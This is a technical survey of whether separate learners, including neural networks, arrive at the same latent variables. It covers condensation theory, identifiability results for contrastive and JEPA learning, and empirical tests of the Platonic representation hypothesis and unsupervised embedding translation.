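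Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, gives each model a separate latent for every set of observables. For example, the XY latent *contributes* to X and Y, and the XYZ latent contributes to X, Y and Z. Many of these latents may be constants. The only requirement is that the latents contributing to an observable together determine it.

### The conditioned score

Abram Demski explains the theory in a 2025 review, *Condensation*, by imagining an information desk. The latents are notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. A good filing system keeps the pile small for any set of questions.

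The latents *above* a given latent are those that contribute to everything it contributes to and to something else as well. A latent's cost is its entropy given the latents above it. The *conditioned score* of a set S of observables is the total cost of the latents that contribute to anything in S:

score(S) = Σ H(Λₐ | latents above Λₐ), summed over every set a that overlaps S.

The clerk always fetches a notebook together with the ones above it, so we count only the information it adds to them, which is its conditional entropy. Suppose the lamp is on in 90% of night pictures and 10% of day pictures. The lamp by itself still has one bit of entropy, but someone who knows whether it is day needs only 0.47 bits more.

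Here are the scores for three ways of assigning the original, independent facts to latents. "Separate" stores each whole picture in its own latent. "One notebook" puts all five facts in the XYZ latent. "Lamp too high" puts day and lamp in the XYZ latent and each flicker in its own latent.

| Observables | Entropy (bits) | Separate | One notebook | Lamp too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
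| Y | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| X and Y | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| X and Z | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Y and Z | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

If the XYZ latent is day, the XY latent is the lamp, and each picture keeps its own flicker, every score equals the entropy. No score can be lower than that:

1. The latents that contribute to S determine S, so their joint entropy is at least H(S).
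2. We can build up that joint entropy by adding the latents one at a time, starting from the top. Each adds at most its cost, because the latents above it are already there. So the score is at least the joint entropy.

A score can therefore exceed H(S) by exactly the sum of two amounts: how much the latents depend on one another in ways that the latents above them don't explain, and how much uncertainty S leaves about the latents that contribute to it.

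### When every score can be minimal

Eisenstat calls a model in which every score equals the entropy a *perfect condensation*. He proves that a model is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Each latent is a function of any single observable it contributes to.
- Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of all the others except those below it.

The first condition follows from the scores of single observables, since X must determine every latent that contributes to it. The second condition follows from the score of the whole set.

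With only two observables, these conditions make the XY latent an exact natural latent, so noise prevents them from holding exactly here too. On the noisy-copy source with q = 0.1, storing the flips separately gives the pair a score of 2 bits, although its entropy is only 1.47 bits. Using X as the XY latent lowers the score to 1.47 bits, but then someone who wants only Y has to read 1.47 bits to learn 1 bit.

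Three observables can also fail without any noise. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be 1 exactly when they differ. Consider this combination of scores:

score(X) + score(Y) + score(Z) − score(XY) − score(XZ) − score(YZ) + score(XYZ).

A latent that contributes to one observable is counted 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 times, and one that contributes to two is counted 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 times. Only the XYZ latent remains, so the combination equals its size in bits. In the camera example that is 3 + 3 + 2 − 4 − 4 − 4 + 5 = 1 bit, for day or night. For the three bits here, the entropies give 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −1, and a latent's size cannot be negative. The scores must therefore exceed the entropies by at least one bit in total, and by at least n bits for strings of n such triples. Demski was referring to this obstacle when noting that some data cannot be condensed even approximately. Information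 theorists call the combination of entropies *interaction information*. With this sign convention, it is negative whenever the observables give more information together than their separate overlaps suggest.

### What two perfect models have in common

If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, each of Alice's latents *together with those above it* determines the corresponding group in Bob's model and is determined by it. The proof relies on the fact that a mediator determines every redundant variable, and applies this fact once for each observable after the first. For example, Alice's XYZ latent is a function of X alone, of Y alone and of Z alone.

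1. In Bob's model, X and Y are independent given his XYZ and XY latents, since those are the only ones that contribute to both. They therefore mediate between X and Y, and so determine Alice's latent.
2. Given his XYZ latent alone, his XY latent is independent of Z. Alice's latent is a function of Z, and also of his XYZ and XY latents together. So his XYZ latent determines it without help.

Stopping after the first step gives the match for the XY latents and those above them.

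The XY latents need not match on their own. Suppose Alice's XY latent records whether the lamp is on, while Bob's records whether the lighting is normal, meaning that the lamp is on at night or off by day. Both models are perfect. But if whether it is day and whether the lamp is on are independent fair coin flips, knowing one XY latent gives no information about the other. To translate "the lighting is normal" into "the lamp is on", you also need to know whether it is day. A natural latent avoids this problem because it has nothing above it.

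### Natural latents as a special case

Any natural latent Λ can be turned into a condensation. We make Λ the top latent, store each observable in its own latent, and keep the remaining latents constant. For any set S of observables, the score exceeds its minimum by the mediation error among the observables in S plus H(Λ|S). If the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, no score exceeds its minimum by more than 2ε. When both errors are zero, the matching theorem implies that the top latents of two condensations built this way determine each other, which is the uniqueness result for natural latents.

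The converse result is weaker. In a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one observable together mediate between the observables, because every other latent contributes to only one. A single observable may not reveal all of these shared latents, but the full set of observables with any one left out does, since a latent that contributes to at least two still contributes to one that remains. A latent that mediates and meets this looser redundancy condition is a *weak natural latent*.

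In the camera example, day and lamp together form a weak natural latent, because any two pictures show the lamp even though Z alone doesn't. The same construction works for any subset of the observables, so one condensation contains many weak natural latents. If the observables in a subset share no structure below the subset's top latent and the latents above it, the weak natural latent is also an ordinary natural latent. For example, day and lamp form an ordinary natural latent for X and Y alone.

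### When information leaks into a neighbouring latent

The proof for perfect models also works with errors. Suppose every score in both models is within ε of its minimum. Each picture then leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's XYZ latent, and each time the proof relies on independence in Bob's model, at most ε bits of dependence remain. The first step therefore contributes at most 3ε bits of error and the second at most 2ε, so Bob's XYZ latent leaves at most 5ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

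When errors are larger, it can be better to compare a latent with several of the other agent's latents, not only its counterpart. Suppose Bob has filed the lamp too high, as in the last column of the table. Only one of his seven scores is wrong, by one bit. Alice's XYZ latent, which is day or night, leaves one bit of uncertainty about Bob's XYZ latent, but her XYZ and XY latents together leave none.

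Eisenstat's general result, the *objectivity theorem*, allows for this. To bound the uncertainty about one of Bob's latents, you choose some sets of observables. You then add up the uncertainty that each set leaves about his latent and the unexplained dependence in Alice's model each time two sets are combined. The choice of sets also determines which of Alice's latents you may use. In the example, choosing X, Y and Z separately allows only her XYZ latent, but Z adds one bit of error because it doesn't show the lamp. Choosing only X and Y removes that error but also allows her XY latent. Using more sets usually narrows the match but adds error terms.

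### Concepts that need many observations

A single roll reveals little about a die's bias, so any model with the bias as a shared latent scores poorly on single rolls. Eisenstat addresses this in *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, with a property called *almost perfect condensation*. It requires that there are not too many latents, that they are nearly independent in the way the hierarchy implies, and that each latent, together with the latents above it, is nearly determined by any large enough group of the observables it contributes to.

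Eisenstat's example uses many dice drawn from a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and the shared latents are the biases. Each bias contributes to every sum that involves its die, and enough of those sums should determine it. But if two dice appeared in nearly the same sums, it would be hard to tell which bias belonged to which die. Eisenstat calls a model *well-separated* if different latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables.

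How closely two almost perfect models match depends on this separation. If both models are well-separated, their latents should correspond one to one. If only Alice's model is well-separated, Bob's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one of her latents. If neither is, each latent is still nearly determined by a few of the other agent's latents. The survey describes these results informally, without full proofs.

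A random walk shows why a few-to-one match may be the best we can expect. At each step, a walker moves one unit left or right with equal probability. Alice summarises the walk by recording the walker's position at a step near the middle of the walk, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Bob does the same but picks slightly different steps. Suppose Alice records step 500, and Bob records steps 480 and 510. With no data, the standard deviation of the position at step 500 is about 22 units. Knowing the position at step 480 reduces that to 4.5, and knowing it at both of Bob's steps reduces it to 2.6. A few of Bob's latents together therefore nearly replace Alice's, although no single one corresponds to it.

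The number of observations can also be a poor guide to how informative they are. If the observables are the colours of points in an image, you learn less about the shape of a large region from a hundred adjacent points than from a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a condition on how well the points cover the region. But the coverage needed depends on scale. You should be able to recover a tree's position without sampling every branch, though you must sample a branch to recover its shape. The theory works best when trees are much larger than branches, but many natural scenes have structure at every scale in between. Eisenstat has no satisfactory theorem for such cases yet.

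### Objections to the theory

The information desk is a somewhat artificial model of thought. Shared notebooks save reading only because guests may ask several questions at once. If each guest asked one question, a separate notebook for each answer would work just as well, and general concepts would be unnecessary. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, since separate notebooks repeat a lot of material. The score also ignores computing time, so a clerk with a very short notebook might need years to calculate an answer.

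As in the translation theorem, both agents must start with the same observables. Demski compares these to the readings of scientific instruments in *Condensation and relevance* (2026). The agents don't have to agree on every reading, but they must agree on which quantities their concepts should explain. I think this assumption is the most likely to fail between very different agents, because deciding what counts as one observable already requires some concepts.

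Another difficulty arises when the latents are actual strings and the score counts their length. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a long random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. The natural model has one latent for the 70% and a small one for each bit. Each bit has only 0.88 bits of entropy, but no string that records it can be shorter than one bit. The shared latent therefore saves nothing unless the model groups many bits together, which raises the score for questions about single bits. Demski proposes symbols that add different amounts to the score, so that a likely outcome adds less. Eisenstat has a similar remedy, in which the top latent assigns probabilities to the other strings and each string's contribution to the score depends on its probability.

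The theory also doesn't explain how to find a good condensation. Fifty observables have about 10¹⁵ subsets, and each could have its own latent. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, avoided searching them all by taking candidate concepts from inside small language models. He turned each into a yes-or-no variable and assigned it to the word positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity using a few active features at a time, got 86% of the way to the true concepts' score.

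When the shared concept was which of 50 words had opened a prompt, the autoencoder did worse than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Kirchner allowed each method four features. The autoencoder's features were each on for only one word, so together they carried only about 0.56 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. The features from principal component analysis were each on for about a fifth of the words, and four such features can carry up to 2.9 bits.

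These experiments test the score as a way of ranking methods, but not the theory's main claim that two models with good scores contain the same concepts. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts match as the theorem predicts.

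## When can a shared variable be learned from paired data?

The guarantees so far require knowing the joint distribution of X and Y, but a learner usually has only samples, such as pairs of pictures taken at the same moment or photographs with captions. Even an unlimited supply of unpaired pictures would not be enough to identify the latents that produced them, because a flexible model can explain the same pictures with many different sets of latents.

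### Why single observations are not enough

Suppose a picture depends on two latents, the brightness of a lamp and the brightness of the daylight, which are independent and follow the same normal distribution. We can plot each picture as a point, with lamp brightness on one axis and daylight brightness on the other. If we rotate every point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the distribution stays the same, because the density of the points depends only on that distance. The two new coordinates are therefore also independent.

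A model could use the twisted coordinates as its latents and untwist them before generating the picture. It would give every picture the same probability as the true model does, but each of its latents would mix lamp and daylight. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable when the function from latents to data can be any nonlinear function, even if the latents are independent.

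A second picture can remove the ambiguity. If someone photographs the room again after the daylight has changed but the lamp has not, the true latent for the lamp has the same value in both pictures. In the twisted model, a change in daylight alters the distance from the centre, and therefore the rotation, so both latents usually change. A learning method that requires one latent to stay constant within each pair can therefore reject the twisted model.

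### The theorem on content and style

von Kügelgen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2021. Each picture is a function f of its content c, which both pictures in a pair share, and its style s, which may change. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each picture determines all of its latents exactly.
- The latents are continuous, and their probability density is positive almost everywhere.
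- Every style variable has some chance of changing between the two pictures, and can then move to any value close to its old one.
- The learner knows how many content variables there are.

Content and style may depend on each other. The learner trains an encoder g, with one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable, to minimise

E‖g(X) − g(Y)‖² − H(g(X)).

The first term penalises disagreement within a pair. The second rewards outputs that spread out, as measured by the differential entropy H. The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimises this loss computes h(c) for some invertible function h. The encoder's output therefore contains all the information about the content and none about the style, except what the content implies.

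The proof has three parts:

1. Some encoder achieves perfect agreement and the greatest possible spread at once, by computing the content and rescaling it to a uniform distribution. Every encoder that minimises the loss must therefore do both.
2. Perfect agreement means that a small change in style cannot alter the output. Many small changes lead from any style to any other, so the output depends on content alone.
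3. A smooth function that turns the content into a uniform distribution, with the same number of variables, must be invertible.

The second part is the same walk along connected observations that defined the common part, now with continuous values. Content is the common part of the two pictures, but it need not be a natural latent. If the daylight changes only slightly between the pictures, each still helps predict the daylight in the other, and the lamp does not account for this dependence.

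The third part relies on smoothness. Suppose the content is one number c, uniform between 0 and 1. Then |2c − 1| is also uniform between 0 and 1, and it is always the same for two pictures with the same content, but it has the same value at c = 0.2 and c = 0.8. The theorem excludes this function only because it has a kink at c = 0.5, and neural networks often contain components that can produce such kinks.

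The loss used in contrastive learning, which keeps different pairs apart, approaches the loss above as the number of comparisons grows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues ran simulations with five content and five style variables, using data generated to fit the assumptions. They predicted the true content from the encoder's output with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect prediction.

Results on rendered pictures of objects depended on how the second view was made. When it was a small crop, the encoder recovered the background hue almost perfectly, but its output identified the object's class only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven classes. Adding colour distortion, so that hue no longer matched within a pair, raised class accuracy to 100%. With crops alone, the encoder had apparently learned the easiest shared feature and not the class, although it was able to learn both.

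The theorem concerns the exact minimum of an average over infinitely many pairs, so it does not establish how many pairs would be enough. It also does not cover ordinary measurement error. Noise can count as a style variable, but only if both the noise and the content can be recovered from the picture. Two cameras that measure a room's brightness with small unknown errors do not meet this condition, and their readings have no common part.

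### Different sensors and partial overlap

The 2021 theorem uses the same function f for both views, which suits a picture and an altered copy of it. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) allow a different function for each view, as for a camera and a microphone, and add latents that affect only one view. They prove that contrastive learning with a separate encoder for each view still recovers the shared content up to an invertible function, and they support the result with simulations and image-text pairs.

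With more than two views, different groups of views may share different latents. In the earlier example of three cameras, all three see the daylight but only two see the lamp. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* that a learner can recover the whole block of latents common to any group of views. If the daylight and the lamp have continuous brightness levels, the learner can recover the daylight from all three cameras, and the daylight and lamp as one block from the two that see the lamp.

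The block may mix its members in any invertible way, so the first two cameras are not enough to isolate the lamp. Condensation has the same limitation, since it matches a latent only together with the latents above it. Yao and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes isolate the remainder too, if it is independent of the other latents.

Training a separate encoder for every group would become impractical as the number of views grows, because with ten views each view belongs to 511 groups of two or more. Yao and colleagues instead train one encoder per view. For each group, they also train on–off switches that select the encoder outputs its members share.

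These methods need all the views of a scene at once. Such data are scarce for some combinations, such as text, images and touch, but pairs are easier to find. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, give conditions under which pairs are enough. The views paired with a given view must together respond to every direction in which the latents it shares with them can vary, though no single one has to respond to them all. The shared latents are again recovered as a block, up to an invertible function. Li and colleagues used the idea to connect touch sensors and three-dimensional shapes to an existing language model without retraining it.

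Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, go further and recover each latent separately, up to a rescaling of its values. They assume that few latents influence one another directly, and that shared latents can influence private ones but not the reverse. They also require that each view has another view with which it shares no latents. If Alice's and Bob's views share any latents, those two views alone cannot meet this last condition, so they would need more views.

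### When every latent drifts

All these theorems assume that something stays exactly the same across the views, but everything may move a little between two frames of a video. *Joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs) learn from such pairs by predicting one observation's representation from the other's, without reconstructing pixels. One version, LeJEPA, brings the representations of related observations close together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian, with independent components of equal variance.

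In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved the first identifiability theorem for these models. They assume n independent Gaussian latents z with mean 0 and variance 1. In the second view, each latent has drifted to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. An unknown function turns z into one observation and z′ into the other. The theorem says that any encoder that minimises the LeJEPA loss outputs Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

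The proof splits each output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between the two views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. At ρ = 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while an output with its variance split equally between the linear and quadratic parts has a correlation of 0.855. Minimising the distance between the two representations means maximising these correlations, so the best encoder is linear in the latents. The same calculation shows why the readings of a Gaussian pair attain its maximal correlation.

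Under this theorem, the latents can be recovered even though X and Y have no common part. Every latent drifts, so no informative function of X always equals a function of Y. If Alice applied the encoder to X and Bob applied it to Y, each would recover the latents behind their own data, but corresponding outputs would have a correlation of only ρ and would not always match.

The Gaussian assumption is essential. Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent latents, steady distributions and additive noise, only Gaussian latents guarantee a linear result. They also bound the damage when training stops short of the minimum. If the loss is δ above its minimum and the outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the average squared error, summed over all latents, is at most

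D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For δ = 0.01, this is 0.059 at ρ = 0.9 but 0.76 at ρ = 0.99. When two views are nearly identical, a quadratic feature is almost as stable as a linear one, so a large distortion can cause only a small shortfall in the loss.

In simulations that met the assumptions, LeJEPA undid a twist like the one described above and recovered 1,024 latents with an R² above 0.999. A contrastive method with a fixed setting did much worse on large problems, with an R² of 0.57 for 128 latents. Klindt and colleagues then trained encoders on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the true angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation. When the pictures came from the arm's actual movements towards targets, the true angles never explained more than half. Those movements broke several assumptions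 at once, so the test does not show which one mattered most.

Joint angles also wrap around, unlike Gaussian variables. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to latents such as directions on a sphere, and shows that the Gaussian's special role does not always carry over. Other work removes the remaining rotation, which could still mix lamp and daylight. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses a record of the agent's actions to recover individual latents, and *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover them up to relabelling and sign without reconstructing the data.

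### Separating shared from private information

Contrastive learning discards whatever the two views do not share. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, keep both parts. An autoencoder compresses data into a few latents and then reconstructs the data from them. Theirs has an encoder for each view, which produces a common latent and a private one. The training loss adds up:

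- the error in reconstructing both views;
- a penalty, measured by KL divergence, when the two encoders give different distributions for the common latent;
- a small charge for information in the common latent and a larger one for information in the private latents.

The difference in penalties encourages the model to put shared information in the common latent, while the separate penalty for disagreement keeps private information out. During training, the model also reconstructs both views from the common latent of one encoder, chosen at random.

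Kleinman and colleagues allow the common latent to be random, as long as both views imply the same distribution for it. This randomness adds no information beyond the common part, as the proof of the Gács–Körner theorem showed. They prove that with sufficiently flexible networks their method recovers the common part as a block. The proof uses a penalty weight of zero on information in the common latent and less than 1 on private information, whereas the experiments used weights of 0.1 and 10, respectively.

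The method was tested on pairs of computer-drawn scenes. Both pictures in a pair had the same object size, shape and viewing angle, but the colours of the floor, wall and object were chosen independently for each picture. The table shows how many bits of information about each factor could be extracted from each latent.

| Factor | True entropy | In common latent | In private latent |
|---|---|---|---|
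| Floor colour | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Size | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

(The values reported as zero were very slightly negative estimates.) The common latent held 8.5 of the 8.9 shared bits and nothing about the colours. This separation is clean, but the amount of common information is harder to measure when the factors are unknown. The model's own measure of the information in the common latent came to 15 bits, and Kleinman and colleagues warn that this measure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information.

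In another test, each pair showed two handwritten digits of the same class, rotated by different amounts. A contrastive learner kept the class but lost the rotation, while the autoencoder kept both in separate latents.

The scenes suited the method because their shared factors were exactly equal and their private factors were independent. These conditions make the shared factors an exact natural latent. With noisy data, the common part may be a constant, and the result then depends on how heavily the loss penalises small disagreements.

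de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, make that kind of compromise adjustable. They train a neural version of the Gray–Wyner storage scheme, with one shared file and two private ones. The loss charges β for each bit in the shared file and 1 for each bit in a private file, in addition to the errors on two tasks. With β = 1, the network minimises the total amount stored, which favours a large shared file. With β = 2, it minimises the total that the two users read, because both of them read the shared file, and this favours a small one.

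On artificial data, the shared file held more than the estimated mutual information at β = 1, as Wyner common information does, and less at β = 2, as Gács–Körner common information does. In three computer-vision experiments, the network needed on average 82% fewer bits in total than separate compressors for the two tasks. Both tasks used the same input, however, so one encoder saw everything. These experiments show that a network can learn to divide information, but not that two observers with different data would divide it the same way.

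### Shared variables inside language models

The views can also be the internal states of AI systems. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers several language models working on the same question and treats their internal states as functions of underlying variables, which it calls thoughts. In its example, two agents choose how to get to the airport. One cares about luggage and speed and picks a car, while the other cares about speed and punctuality and picks a train.

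The main theorem is that a learner can recover the thoughts shared by any pair of agents without mixing in thoughts that only one of them has. This holds if the states together determine all the thoughts, the states' sensitivity to each thought varies enough across situations, and the learner chooses an explanation with as few links as possible between thoughts and states.

In the example, the true explanation has four links, two for each agent. Suppose a learner replaced "speed" with a blend of speed and luggage. The second agent's state depends on speed but not luggage, so the learner would need both the blend and luggage to explain that state, bringing the total to five links. The sparsest explanation therefore keeps speed separate from luggage.

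Zheng and colleagues state a similar theorem for private thoughts, but it appears to need the further condition that some part of the first agent's state depends on luggage and not on speed. Otherwise, the learner can replace "luggage" with luggage plus speed without increasing the number of links, because the first agent still depends on two variables and the second agent's links do not change.

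Their practical method works in rounds:

1. Each agent writes an answer, and the system collects its internal state at the last token.
2. An autoencoder compresses all the agents' states together into a set of latents, with a penalty that favours few links.
3. For each agent, the system selects the latents linked to its state and weights them by how many agents share them.
4. A small network turns the selection into vectors that the system places before the agent's next input.

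Zheng and colleagues tested groups of three agents on two sets of mathematics problems, using five language models. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, a single agent solved 43.6% of the harder set, a group whose members were fine-tuned for specialised roles solved 75.8%, and a group using the new method solved 93.0%. The new method was more accurate than fine-tuning in nine of the ten comparisons, although a few of the gains were within the margin of error. The exception was Llama 3 on the easier set, where the new method scored 68.4% and fine-tuning scored 69.2%.

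Neither baseline passes internal states between agents, so the results show that exchanging them helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on recovering the right thoughts. The set-up also differs greatly from agreement without communication, because one encoder reads every agent's state and sends the result back. Zheng and colleagues could check recovery directly in artificial data with known latents. There, their method separated shared from private variables, but an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty did not.

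### Learners that train separately

Most of the theorems leave the learner free to relabel what it recovers. If Alice's and Bob's encoders train together, the penalty for disagreement forces both to use the same labels. If each instead collects their own pairs and trains alone, Alice recovers h(c) and Bob recovers k(c), where h and k are different invertible functions of the same content c. A translation between the two representations then exists, but neither agent knows what it is.

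To learn the translation between their representations, the two agents need examples that both have encoded. The number they need depends on which theorem applies. Under the LeJEPA theorem, the two representations differ by a rotation or reflection, so n examples are enough for n latents, provided that the encoded examples are linearly independent and the encoders are exact. If the translation could be any smooth invertible function, no fixed number of examples would determine it.

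*Social-JEPA* (2026) shows why a JEPA trained only to predict, with no constraint on the distribution of its representations, leaves at least a linear ambiguity. If an encoder and a predictor achieve zero error, multiplying every representation by any fixed invertible matrix and adjusting the predictor to match also gives zero error. Separately trained models may therefore differ by a linear function. This argument leaves open whether they can differ in other ways, which the LeJEPA theorem rules out for Gaussian latents.

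Translation also requires Alice and Bob to have recovered the same content, which their choice of pairs can prevent. In experiments by von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder trained on colour distortions kept much of the information about an object's position but lost the hue of the background, while one trained on large crops kept the hue and lost the position. Both trained on the same kind of scene, but relabelling cannot convert the hue that one encoder kept into the position that the other kept.

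## Do separately trained AI systems arrive at the same internal variables?

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Two separately trained networks may use lists of different lengths, and the individual numbers in one list may not correspond to those in the other. Researchers therefore usually compare relationships between inputs, by checking whether pictures or texts with similar embeddings in one network also have similar embeddings in the other.

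### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the pictures and texts that networks learn from correspond to those shadows.

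To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose embeddings were closest in the vision model. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in the language model. The score is the average fraction of the ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten closest captions.

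Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher against vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning the two lists of ten shared 1.6 items on average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another on photographs of places. Models that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak models did.

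Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes an idealised world in which every picture and every caption determines the underlying event exactly. Some contrastive learners would then assign the same similarities between events, up to a constant, whether they were trained on pictures or captions. The similarity of two events would measure how much more often they occur close together in time than by chance. In such a world, the event is an exact natural latent, because either observation determines the event and the event determines both observations. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues accept that this may limit convergence.

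### Correcting the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why large models can appear similar by chance. One is the length of their embeddings, the lists of numbers they produce for each input. A common similarity measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other, and gives a score from 0 to 1. If two models each produced d independent random numbers for every input, their CKA on n inputs would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 numbers and 1,024 inputs, these unrelated models would score about 0.5.

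The other reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is greater by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions among the pictures many times and repeat the whole analysis after each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. They count only the similarity above a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the score based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

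However, ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so even this score measures only broad resemblance. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be whichever other car is there. With more to choose from, a vision model can instead find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

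For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in equally large collections. When Koepke and colleagues made the lists always contain 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

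Short captions only partly explain why vision models agree less with language models than with each other. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then, the CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of the CKA between vision models. On a stricter measure that compares the full ranking of similarities, the figure was only 51–58%.

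Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend, in which stronger language models aligned more closely with vision models. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, models stronger than the best one in the original study aligned less closely with vision models than the trend predicted. When they used two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

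### Translation without paired examples

If two models organise texts in nearly the same way, it might be possible to match their embeddings without knowing which ones come from the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with a method called vec2vec. It converts the embeddings of either model into a common space, and from there into the space of the other model. Its training combines several requirements:

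- Translated embeddings should have the same overall distribution as real ones. A second network learns to tell the two apart, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
- An embedding that goes to the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Texts that are similar before translation should be similar afterwards.
- An embedding that enters the common space should be recoverable from it.

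For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. They then translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the closest match among 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. Across five text models, the closest match was the correct text between 82% and 100% of the time. When they removed either the return-trip requirement or the similarity requirement for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to about zero.

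Three of the five models were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings were already so compatible that the correct text came first at least 99% of the time with no translation at all. The pairs built on different models are the better test. For those pairs, accuracy was also between 82% and 100%, but it depended on favourable conditions:

- On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, it was between 1% and 60%.
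- For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, it ranged from 0% to 72%.
- In one test with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, it was 1%. With 50,000 it was 81%.
- In a test of 15 training runs between two unrelated models, only three reached 80%.

Jha and colleagues reported the best of several vec2vec runs. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) point out that someone without paired examples cannot tell which run is best, so they averaged over runs. They measured the fraction of candidates that are closer to the translated embedding than the correct one is, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for random guessing. On text models, vec2vec averaged 0.41, a simpler method called mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003, and their method, GeoWarP, scored zero to four decimal places. The spaces match closely, so unstable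 training explains most of vec2vec's failures on these texts.

GeoWarP looks for a rotation that carries one set of embeddings onto the other:

1. It divides each model's embeddings into 30 clusters, and matches the clusters so that the similarities among them agree as well as possible. It repeats this on many random samples and averages the results.
2. It uses the matched clusters to pair individual embeddings provisionally, and calculates the rotation that brings the pairs closest together.
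3. It pairs the rotated embeddings again, recalculates the rotation, and repeats.

Two models' embeddings can be aligned without paired examples only if the cloud of embeddings has a distinctive shape. The Gaussian representations that LeJEPA is designed to produce would be the worst case, because a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation. Two such models could match perfectly up to a rotation, and no number of unpaired embeddings would be enough to identify the rotation.

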